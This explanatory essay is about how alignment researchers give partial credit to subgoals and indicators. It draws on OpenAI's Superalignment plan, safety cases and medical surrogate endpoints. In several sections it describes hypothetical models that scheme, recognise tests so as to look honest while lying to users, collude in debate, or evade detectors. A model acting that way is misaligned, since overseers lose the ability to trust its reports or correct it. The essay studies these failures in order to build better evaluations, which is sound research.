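# Intermediate indicators and partial credit for long-horizon alignment goals

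## What is partial credit for an alignment goal, and why would anyone give it?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend, including when they cannot check what it does. The work of 2023's chatbots was often easy to check. TIME gives the example of a chief executive who asks GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, how to maximise her company's profits. She would probably notice if the advice would bankrupt the company. Alignment researchers worry more about later systems, whose advice may be too complex for anyone to evaluate.

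The overall goal, or *target*, of this research is to align AI systems more capable than their overseers. Nobody has reached it, and nobody has a test that would show whether they had. Researchers and companies still report progress on parts of it. A *subgoal* is a part of the target that people can pursue and judge separately. An *indicator* is a quantity they can measure and take as a sign of progress on a subgoal or on the target itself. *Partial credit* means counting this kind of progress as progress on the target. Examiners do something similar when they give marks for correct working in an unfinished proof. But examiners know how the finished proof should look, while nobody knows what a complete solution to alignment looks like, so it is an open question how much partial credit is worth.

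### The Superalignment plan

All of these pieces appear in one plan, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). It announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power ("compute") it had already secured.

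The company started this work because it expected its existing methods to stop working. The main one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. That helps only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one.

To align superintelligence, OpenAI planned first to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do the team's own work, and then to use vast amounts of compute to scale that work up. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the usual argument for this route, which is that making superintelligence safe may take a lot of work in very little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. In a podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike called the automated researcher an "instrumental goal". He said that after two years the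 team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher, and should have broken the problem down enough that most of the remaining work was engineering. After three years the automated researcher should be mostly done, if models had become capable enough. The deadline for the whole plan was mid-2027.

OpenAI named five parts of the work. Each is a subgoal, and for each a researcher can find something to count.

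| Part of the plan | Its purpose | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Use AI systems to help people judge work that they struggle to judge alone | How often people with AI help find a planted flaw |
| Generalization | Understand and control how models extend human oversight to tasks that people cannot supervise | How much of the gap between a weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model the weak teacher's labels close |
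| Robustness | Search automatically for problematic behaviour | How often the search provokes such behaviour |
| Automated interpretability | Search automatically for problems inside the model | The share of the model's internal units that have a good explanation |
| Adversarial testing | Train misaligned models on purpose and check that the other methods detect them | The share of those models that the methods catch |

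Scalable oversight and generalization were meant to train the automated researcher, robustness and interpretability to validate it, and adversarial testing to check the whole pipeline. In the simplest form of scalable oversight, Leike told Filan, one model writes code and a second criticises it. People are bad at finding bugs, but they can usually confirm one that the critic has pointed out. For automated interpretability, his team had shown GPT-4 the activity of single neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and had it propose an explanation for each. Language models then scored the explanations. Leike conceded that most of them weren't very good, but the procedure could cover every neuron in the model. For adversarial testing, he imagined training a model to pursue a harmless secret aim, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and seeing whether the team's methods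 exposed it.

In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Success therefore depended on the judgement of experts, and OpenAI set no numerical threshold for it. Yet in the same announcement, OpenAI listed "increasingly useful metrics for progress" among its reasons for optimism. This is a simple form of partial credit, because OpenAI treated measured progress on parts of the problem as a reason to believe that the whole problem could be solved.

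OpenAI dissolved the team before it reached its first milestone. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the team had been dissolved and would be folded into OpenAI's broader research. About 25 people remained to be reassigned, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got anything close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. One of these people added that the company had never made clear how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The team's fate is also poor evidence on whether OpenAI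 had chosen the right parts, since those parts never got the time or the compute that the plan assumed.

### Why nobody can score the target directly

The most informative test of an alignment method would be to deploy a powerful AI system and watch what it does. But *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) points out that nobody can safely deploy an advanced AI where it could do serious harm just to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers therefore study proxies, which they can measure and hope will track what they care about, such as tests of a model's honesty, experiments on models with a deliberately trained flaw, and probes that read a model's internal states. Somebody then has to judge how much they can infer from each result about the system that people will actually use.

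Drug testing has a milder version of the same problem. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, uses it to illustrate a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Testing a drug on a patient gives direct feedback but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show how it works in a body. Research that makes AI more capable has tolerable options all along this range. A developer who wants a model to make money can test it on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, and then by the value of a company it runs. Each step gives more direct feedback and risks more money, but the developer can survive a loss and try again. Griffin's point concerns only the feedback, and the money-making model may still turn out to be misaligned. For the alignment of superintelligence, getting the most direct feedback would mean releasing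 a misaligned system, observing the catastrophe and then correcting the model.

This matters because science normally relies on having the chance to correct its mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use the case to show that whole fields can misjudge their evidence for a long time and still recover. But an overoptimistic safety assessment can lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

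A second difficulty, which arises even when catastrophe isn't at stake, is that researchers often don't have the right answers to compare with. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described two usual ways of getting them, which are to test an answer directly, for example by running a piece of code, or to pay a better expert for better answers. Experts can't help once AI systems are ahead of all of them, and there are some outcomes nobody wants to produce just to measure them. Leike's example was the question of whether an AI agent's long series of actions harmed a human. He proposed planting flaws instead. A researcher who deliberately damages an answer may not know how good the original was, but she knows that the damaged version is very probably worse, and she can check whether her overseers notice. The planted flaws have to resemble the ones an AI system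 would really produce, which is difficult to achieve, so this substitute for the right answer is itself a proxy.

Leike has since argued that the missing score is less of an obstacle than it looks. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he moved to the AI company Anthropic, he says people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. He argues that they will be able to understand the model's work because alignment research is their own field. The path from present models to that one also seems gradual to him, so safeguards can develop along with the models.

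This is a good argument for aiming at the nearer goal, and the Superalignment plan took the same approach, but it does not make that goal easy to score. Leike told Filan in 2023 that alignment researchers disagree about so much that he would hesitate to treat their verdicts as the truth. In his 2026 essay, he also grants that once models act in ways people no longer understand, improving them will feel like raising a score on a test that the researchers cannot inspect and do not fully trust. Griffin thinks the whole dispute may stem from deeper disagreements, including one about how much today's experiments teach us about superhuman systems.

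### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In a 2024 post called *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*, Leike named this difference in how well people can check a piece of work. Bowkis and colleagues define crisp and fuzzy as the two ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria by which someone can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

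Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. People cannot write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but they recognise one without trouble, and their verdicts are good enough to train a model on. The dangerous cases are the ones Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where human judgement goes wrong systematically. More human ratings do not help there, because the raters keep making the same mistakes. Some people find even this distinction too coarse. The essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with "splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens". One of its readers points to tasks that are merely expensive to verify, and expects AI to take those over much sooner than the rest. That seems right, and it matters for partial credit because more money solves the problem of an expensive check but does not help when nobody knows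 how to do the check.

Indicators are appealing mainly because they turn a fuzzy question into a crisp one. For example, "Are we getting better at supervising models smarter than we are?" becomes "What share of the gap did the weak teacher's labels close?", which has a numerical answer that two laboratories can compare. Somebody still has to decide that this gap is worth measuring, and then judge what a higher number implies for a system that does not yet exist. Bowkis and colleagues regard this second step as a difficult fuzzy judgement itself.

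Leike's own 2026 assessment, *Alignment is not solved*, follows the same pattern. It lists several areas where researchers have made progress measurable, including scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, the study of strong models that learn from weaker teachers. It reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team's scalable oversight work focused on them for much of 2025.

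### What people use the credit for

People give partial credit because they have to make decisions before anyone reaches the goal. Some of these decisions are about money and staff. OpenAI included its useful metrics in an announcement that was also a recruitment notice, and anyone who funds alignment research has to compare unfinished projects. Other decisions are about what to work on next. Anthropic's researchers use automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave, for instance by threatening to shut it down, and a third model judges what happened. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls this very imperfect but the best alignment metric available, and says it has been quite useful for deciding what to fix.

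Deployment is the decision with the most at stake. Leike told Filan that he most wanted to avoid a situation where a company has a capable system that is probably aligned, a few experts are still worried, their tests are inconclusive, and each week of delay costs a billion dollars (a figure he didn't mean entirely seriously). He feared this more than an obviously unsafe system, which nobody would release. His remedy was to get very good at measuring how aligned systems are.

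People also use partial credit to support public claims. In a 2026 essay, Leike uses the auditing scores to argue that Anthropic's models became much more aligned over six months of 2025 and that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", but adds that aligning superintelligence remains an unsolved problem. A reader who remembers only the scores will come away with a stronger claim than Leike makes.

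Some of these uses need better evidence than others. A rough score may be good enough for choosing between two training methods, since a wrong choice wastes a few weeks of work and the next experiment may reveal it. The same score could be far too weak to justify releasing a system whose mistakes nobody can undo.

An indicator is informative if a change in it reflects a change in the thing it stands for. Whether it is informative when researchers only measure it is easy to confuse with whether it stays informative once someone is rewarded for raising it. A vocabulary test may be a good measure of how well children read until their teachers start drilling the words on the test. Goodhart's law describes this tendency of measures to fail when people aim at them.

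The Superalignment plan partly addressed the second question. Leike told Filan that he wanted to keep training methods separate from validation methods. A validation method, such as looking inside a model for signs of a hidden plan, gives an independent signal only if nobody selects models for passing it. Otherwise, a model could pass either because it is honest or because training taught it to look honest. Keeping the two separate gets harder as AI systems take over the research. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI agents already optimise against a human-designed alignment metric, the share of the weak-to-strong gap closed. They expect later agents to invent their own metrics, and a flaw in any of these would spread to all the research that optimises against it.

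## Do the parts of the goal add up to the whole?

Even if every indicator were accurate, someone would still have to combine the results into an overall judgment about the target. The right way to combine them depends on how each part of the goal relates to the whole. Software engineers have studied these relations for decades because large systems have many goals and rarely meet all of them fully.

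### Necessary parts, alternatives and evidence

Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues (2002), in *Reasoning with Goal Models*, explain the relations with an invented plan for a car manufacturer. The company wants a higher return on its investment, which requires both selling more cars and making more profit on each one, so these parts are *necessary*. Either making the cars more appealing or expanding into new markets would be enough to sell more of them, so these parts are *alternatives*. The company also wants loyal customers. Better cars and better service make loyalty more likely but don't guarantee it, so these parts only *add evidence* that customers will be loyal.

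In the simplest version of the method, every goal gets a label for full, partial or no evidence that the company has achieved it. A goal with necessary parts takes the lowest label among them, and a goal with alternatives takes the highest. A part that merely contributes can never raise a goal above "partial", even if the company has achieved that part completely. Several contributing parts can't do so either, because the procedure uses the best single label instead of adding them together. This is stricter than ordinary reasoning, in which many weak signs can make a conclusion almost certain, but only if they are reasonably independent of each other. That condition is a serious problem for evidence about alignment.

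On one reading, OpenAI's Superalignment plan contained all of these relations. Training and validation were both necessary, because the plan needed a way to train the automated alignment researcher and a way to check the result. Scalable oversight and generalization were partly alternatives, because overseers who can judge more of a model's work need to rely less on how it generalizes. A good explanation of a neuron was evidence about the model but could not settle what the model would do. Others might call scalable oversight necessary, arguing that generalization has to start from correct labels. On that view, the whole plan fails if scalable oversight fails.

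### Rules for adding credit

Suppose a goal has five necessary parts. Researchers have finished four of them, which score 1, and have not started the last, which scores 0. The arithmetic mean of the scores is 0.8, but their product, minimum, and geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) are all 0. The arithmetic mean fairly describes how much of the list is finished, but it may badly overstate how close anyone is to having an aligned system, because the four finished parts may be of no use without the fifth.

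| Rule | Four parts at 1, one at 0 | Four parts at 1, one at 0.5 | All five at 0.8 | When the rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Strength in one part makes up for weakness in another |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.87 | 0.8 | Strengths make up for weaknesses, but not for a complete absence |
| Product | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | The scores are independent probabilities that necessary parts will work |
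| Minimum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | The weakest part limits the whole |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | Any one part is enough |

How to combine scores also depends on what they mean. A part may score 0.8 because researchers have done 80% of the work, or because they think it has an 80% chance of working. Multiplying chances makes sense, but a product of shares of work is hard to interpret. When any one of several approaches would be enough, taking the highest individual chance can understate the chance that at least one succeeds. With three independent approaches that each have a 50% chance of success, that chance is 87.5%. If they all depend on the same idea, it can fall to 50%.

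*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows how much the rule for combining scores can affect a measure of AI capability. An earlier index took the arithmetic mean of a model's scores on ten mental abilities, with 100% representing the level of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 58%, despite scoring 0 on storing long-term memories. It scores 16% by the geometric mean and 0 by the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight.

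GPT-5's 16% depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any of its inputs is zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. With a floor of one hundredth, GPT-5 would score about 40%. His preferred measure, which averages over a range of rules from arithmetic to harmonic, gives GPT-5 24% but uses the same floor. Such formulas can look more rigorous than a plain average and still depend on a constant chosen for convenience.

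The rule also affects what people work on. Under an arithmetic mean, a researcher earns the same credit for a tenth of a point on any part, which is a reason to choose the easiest. Under a minimum, only work on the weakest part counts. Fourati finds the strict minimum impractical for this reason, since the score doesn't change when only other parts improve. The alignment team at AISI, the UK institute where Bowkis and colleagues work, sees the opposite fault in alignment research. Because it is hard to tell which problems are the most critical, people favor those that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on, and an average would give them a good score even as they neglect others that matter more to the system as a whole.

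### What a sum takes for granted

Any of these rules can give a wrong answer if the list of parts is incomplete. The minimum of five scores doesn't account for a sixth part that nobody has thought of. Safety engineers meet this problem when they list *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, and try to resolve them one by one. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes reporting the number of resolved doubts next to the total, such as 18 out of 20. This method leaves open how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. A careless team can also get a perfect score by listing only three doubts and resolving them all.

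Another assumption is that the parts do not interact. Giorgini and colleagues allow for negative relations between parts. In their example, a higher price raises the profit on each car but makes customers less loyal. In alignment, training can conflict with validation in a similar way. If developers train a model until a deception detector stops reacting, the model's score on the detector improves, but they may have lost the detector as an independent check.

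The value of one part can also depend on another. In an earlier essay in his series on the alignment problem, Carlsmith divides the task into safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint, meaning the ability to hold back AI development when it would be unsafe. He compares the task to exploring a cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a heat lamp that removes the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight that reveals it, and capability restraint keeps the explorers from walking on before the way is clear. The lamp is of little use without the flashlight, because the explorers can't see where to point it. But explorers who are content to stay where they are can manage without a lamp. Carlsmith calls reaching superintelligence's benefits safely "victory", and avoiding catastrophe but giving up some of those benefits a "costly non-failure". So a part that is necessary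 for victory may have a substitute if people accept a costly non-failure.

An average also assumes that the last part is about as hard as the others. If four parts took a year each and the fifth will take twenty years, the researchers have finished 80% of the parts but only 17% of the work. Cossentino, Sabatucci and Mylopoulos (2024), in *Reasoning with Partial Satisfaction in Goal Models*, propose measuring partial success by the effort still needed to complete the goal. This allows unlike parts, such as kilometres of road and the brightness of the lamps along it, to be compared. Their method works where somebody can estimate the remaining effort, as a road builder can, but nobody has a comparable estimate for aligning superintelligence.

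The last part of the goal may be harder than the earlier parts. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". That description and the title can both be true if current models have never posed the difficult part of the problem. Leike's view that the path to a trustworthy automated researcher is gradual suggests instead that the last part may not be harder. Results on current models are consistent with both views.

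Some ways of dividing a goal may create work that the goal did not require. A common one asks researchers first to write down an objective that captures what people want (outer alignment) and then to make an AI system pursue exactly that objective (inner alignment). The essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* objects that the written objective only has to train the system well. It need not be safe for a clever agent to maximise, and producing a safe one seems harder than the entire alignment problem. If that is right, failing at this subgoal would not show that alignment is out of reach, and achieving it would take a lot of unnecessary work.

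Carlsmith's test for an intermediate milestone avoids some of these problems. He writes that a good milestone makes it clear why the rest of the path becomes much easier from there. Giving credit on this basis requires an argument about the remaining work, which a count of finished parts does not provide.

### How correct evidence can support a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues look at how people combine evidence, rather than at parts of a goal that people must achieve. They imagine a programme in which AI agents research the alignment of their successors and produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment can be wrong because individual studies contain errors. It can also be wrong when every study is correct within its stated uncertainty,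 because the uncertainties are correlated and whoever combines them misjudges the correlations.

Bowkis and colleagues give an example of ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Treating the papers as independent makes scheming look unlikely. But all ten may rest on the same theory of how AI models behave, in which case the true probability of scheming is much higher. Bowkis and colleagues don't quantify this, but invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect.

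Suppose a developer thinks, before seeing any evidence, that there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Researchers then run ten studies on it. A safe model is certain to pass each one, while a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. The model passes all ten.

- *If the studies are independent*, a scheming model had a chance of 1 in 1,024 of passing them all. A safe model was certain to. The probability that the model is scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.
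- *If the studies share an assumption*, for instance that the model cannot tell a test from real use, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, then a scheming model may pass everything regardless. Its chance of passing all ten is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024), or about 0.101. The probability that the model is scheming is 0.101 ÷ 1.101, or about 9%.

The second figure is roughly ninety times the first, although no study has reported anything false. The second figure depends heavily on the 10%, which is a guess, but if the chance that the assumption is false were only 1%, the probability would still be about 1.1%.

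More studies of the same kind barely help. An eleventh would move the result from 9.2% to 9.1%, and a thousand more could not bring it below 9%. One equally good study that didn't rely on the shared assumption would bring it down to 4.8%. If researchers get credit for the number of passed tests, they get as much for the eleventh study as for the one that avoids the assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of shared error. AI agents may have the same weights and training data, or may have learned from the same flawed reward signal. Human reviewers share biases. Different pieces of research share methods and concepts. Computer security provides some evidence for the first source, since researchers find that inputs crafted to fool one model also fool others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that these attacks carry over to the extent that the models share structure. It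 warns that if one family of models writes, defends and tests a piece of software, a flaw that the whole family misses could get past every stage.

Looking for pairs of similar studies will not reveal every correlation. If two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent, yet any two determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on each other in this way, and that the pattern can change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

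The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which could prevent a catastrophe by itself. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as with one technique.

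Dung and Mai then compared seven real or proposed alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as early deception by the model or a sudden jump in its abilities. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization share almost all of their weaknesses. These are also the cheap techniques that fit how companies already train models. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but could fail if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, but a deceptive model might evade it. The analysis rests on judgement, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. Still, it gives a reason to value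 a mediocre technique with unusual weaknesses above a better one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

### Why scalable oversight does not yet solve this

Scalable oversight seems a natural remedy, since many of its methods split a hard judgement into easier ones and combine the answers. In debate as originally conceived, the answers combine simply because the claim rests on a chain of deductive steps and holds if every step holds. A judge can therefore examine a single disputed step.

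In a safety assessment, by contrast, each part yields a probability, such as the probability that the model answers a certain type of question honestly given one study. The judge may get every probability right and still not know what they imply together, because that depends on which errors the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols are not suited to overall safety assessments. They also doubt that every part will be easy to judge, because some will themselves be fuzzy tasks on which experts may disagree.

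One option is to use less evidence. An agent could pick out a few key papers, but the result would then depend on its judgement of which papers are key. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that an agent produce a small set of new studies that condense a large body of research. A separate agent sees only this set and tries to predict the conclusions of the original work, and its success is the score. People would have fewer pieces of evidence to check and fewer correlations to worry about. However, an assumption shared by the whole literature could survive the condensing, since it would help the second agent predict the literature's conclusions.

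Reviewers can also give each study less weight when they don't know how far to trust it. This protects them against overconfidence, but it makes research less productive. If a thousand AI-written papers change a careful reader's views only as much as ten good ones would, the number of papers is a poor measure of progress.

### Safety cases and networks of evidence

A more ambitious reply is to write down the whole argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Whoever writes the case must explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and state their assumptions. They break the main claim into smaller and smaller claims until each rests on evidence that someone can inspect. A critic can spot a missing step more easily in this structure than in a list of test results.

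High confidence is hard to reach with this structure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment supports the claim that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The company has to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within another five and shut the model down within one more. These three steps and four supporting claims make seven components. Multiplying invented confidence levels of between 60% and 90% for the components gives about 17% for the whole fragment. To reach 95%, each component would need about 99.3%, and the fragment is only a small piece of a full case.

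Multiplying the probabilities treats the claims as independent, which can make the result too low here. Seven necessary claims at 90% each give 48% if they are independent, but 90% if they always hold or fail together. Barrett and colleagues note that the same team and budget may support detection, revision and shutdown, so some correlation is likely. With the ten passed studies, assuming independence made the result too high, because each study served as a backup for the others. An assessor therefore has to know whether the claims are necessary parts or overlapping evidence before correcting for correlation.

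Barrett and colleagues also apply a more cautious rule, which adds up the doubts about all the claims and subtracts the sum from one. This gives a lower limit on confidence that holds however the claims depend on each other. With the invented figures, the doubts add up to 150%, so the limit is zero. Under both rules, each additional claim that is less than certain lowers the overall confidence, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a hasty one.

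Bayesian belief networks can represent the connections directly. Each claim, assumption or result is a point in a diagram, and arrows show which points influence others. Someone supplies the probability of each point given the points that influence it. The ten-study illustration is a small network of this kind, with the shared assumption as its own point. Barrett and colleagues expect such networks to handle alternatives and claims of unequal importance better than multiplication does. Bowkis and colleagues also mention them as a promising tool, citing *Assurance 2.0* (2020) by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. *Assurance 2.0* sets out a method for recording doubts about a safety case and using them to assess confidence in it.

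A network can correct only for the connections drawn in it, and many of its numbers have to come from judgement. Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models act as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but if the models are copies or close relatives of one another, their agreement may come from shared training. Barrett and colleagues also report that Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using such numbers mainly for less critical systems.

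Written arguments are useful even without a trustworthy final number. AISI thinks it is not yet possible to build full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's, so its researchers write sketches. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what would have to be true for debate to make a system safe, and what research is still missing. The team aims to break alignment proposals into such sketches and leave "unfilled holes" for other researchers to work on. Showing the holes helps guard against the mistake of averaging the parts, because a reader can see that four finished parts do not yet support the main claim.

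Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition helps whenever people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, even if some parts remain difficult. No one knows whether this holds for the hard questions in alignment, but they propose ways to find out. One is to give AI agents sets of correlated events to forecast and see whether they combine the probabilities correctly. Another is to give non-experts questions that experts can already answer and whose parts are correlated in complicated ways, then measure how much each oversight protocol improves the non-experts' judgments.

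## What would make an indicator a valid sign of progress?

A safety case or a Bayesian network is only as good as the measurements that go into it. Psychologists and medical statisticians call an indicator *valid* to the degree that it is informative about what it stands for. They have studied how to establish validity for much longer than AI researchers have, because they often care about things they can't observe directly or can't wait for.

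### Construct validity

Intelligence, depression and honesty are *constructs*, properties that people have to infer from behaviour. A test has *construct validity* if its score gives good grounds for a conclusion about the construct. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats validity as a property of a particular use of a score. A count of the harmful requests that a model refuses may be good evidence of how it treats malicious users but no evidence of whether it would deceive its developer.

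An indicator should pass these tests before anyone aims at it:

- *It agrees with other measures of the same thing.* Two honesty tests built in different ways should put models in roughly the same order. Psychologists call this convergent validity.
- *It differs from measures of other things.* If an honesty test puts models in the same order as a maths exam, it may only be measuring how clever they are. This is discriminant validity.
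- *It gives no credit for empty strategies.* A model that answers every question in the same way should not score well.
- *It predicts the outcome* in cases where people later learn what the outcome was.
- *It moves with the outcome when someone intervenes.* If a new training method raises the score, the outcome should improve too.

It is especially hard to show that an indicator moves with the outcome under intervention. Medical statisticians have the most developed theory of how to show this.

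### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Testing whether a heart drug prevents deaths can take many years and thousands of patients, so researchers often measure something quicker. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe a *surrogate endpoint* as a measure intended to substitute for how a patient feels, functions or survives. Tumour size, for instance, may substitute for survival in a cancer trial.

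In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, such as death. Let λ(t) be the rate at which T occurs at time t among patients who have not yet had it. Prentice's criteria are then:

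- *The surrogate predicts the outcome:* λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t). Knowing a patient's surrogate value changes the estimate of her risk.
- *The surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment:* λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S). Once a doctor knows the surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received adds nothing.
- *The effect carries through:* a treatment that changes S also changes the average risk of T. This excludes cases where benefits to some patients and harms to others cancel out.

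A surrogate that correlates with the outcome meets only the prediction requirement. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make," a line quoted in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard example. Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many premature heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, and that some drugs suppressed those beats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that this evidence led to a drug's approval. The trial then tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack who had at least six premature beats an hour. The investigators first gave each patient a drug and randomised only those whose premature beats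 it suppressed, so every randomised patient had already shown the desired change in the surrogate.

The investigators assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on the placebo (3.5%) had died, according to the final count reported in Journal Watch. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs early.

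Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. As an invented example, suppose that suppressing premature beats lowers a patient's risk of death by two percentage points, but the drug also raises it by seven points through another effect on the heart, for a net increase of five points. Within each group, patients with fewer premature beats still die less often, so the misleading correlation remains. The surrogate fails Prentice's requirement because it doesn't capture the drug's whole effect on the risk of death.

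An alignment method could go wrong in the same way. Training might reduce the number of lies a model tells on an honesty test while also making the model better at recognising tests. Its score would improve even if it lied more often to its users.

Prentice's criteria are hard to satisfy and hard to check. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls full capture of the treatment effect a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Researchers often test for full capture by adjusting for the surrogate and checking whether the treatment still has a statistically significant effect on the final outcome, as *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* does for a multiple sclerosis drug. But a small trial can miss a remaining effect, and the surrogate will then wrongly appear to capture the whole effect.

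Later statisticians estimated how good a surrogate is instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Weir and Taylor describe two such estimates. One measures how well the surrogate predicts the outcome for individual patients. The other measures, across trials, how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Surrogates often predict well for individual patients but poorly across trials. Statisticians can also calculate the smallest improvement in a surrogate that would justify expecting any improvement in the outcome, so a real but small improvement in the surrogate may not be enough.

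The comparison across trials matters most for partial credit. Finding that honest models tend to score well on an honesty test is like comparing individual patients. To learn whether raising the score makes models more honest, researchers would need to measure the change in both the score and actual honesty for each of many training methods.

### Combining several short-term measures

One surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does, so economists have tried using many. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines short-term measures according to how well they predict the long-term outcome. The method uses an experiment that records who was treated and their short-term measures, but not the final outcome. It estimates how those measures relate to the final outcome from historical records that lack treatment data.

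The surrogate index is the average outcome to expect from a person's short-term results S and background X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the long-term outcome, and researchers estimate μ from the historical records. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated and untreated groups. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by four points and reading scores by two. In the records, each extra maths point goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra reading point with a 0.25 percentage point higher chance. The predicted effect of smaller classes is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points. The weights come from the records, so researchers don't have to rely on intuition about whether maths matters more than reading.

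The prediction is correct under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that, for people with the same background, treatment in the experiment was as good as random. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's requirement that the short-term measures capture the treatment's whole effect. *Comparability* means that a given set of short-term results predicts the same final outcome in the experiment as in the records.

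Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results from four places. They hid Riverside's long-term results and, for the other three places, the record of who had received the training. An index based on six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments came close to the programme's true nine-year effect in Riverside. For average employment, the index also gave a standard error 35% smaller than direct observation did. The team hopes researchers will build a library of indices that have passed such tests, so that people evaluating a new training programme can rely on results from earlier ones.

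They could run this check only because they had the hidden results. When no data set contains both the treatment and the final outcome, researchers cannot test surrogacy and have to defend it by argument.

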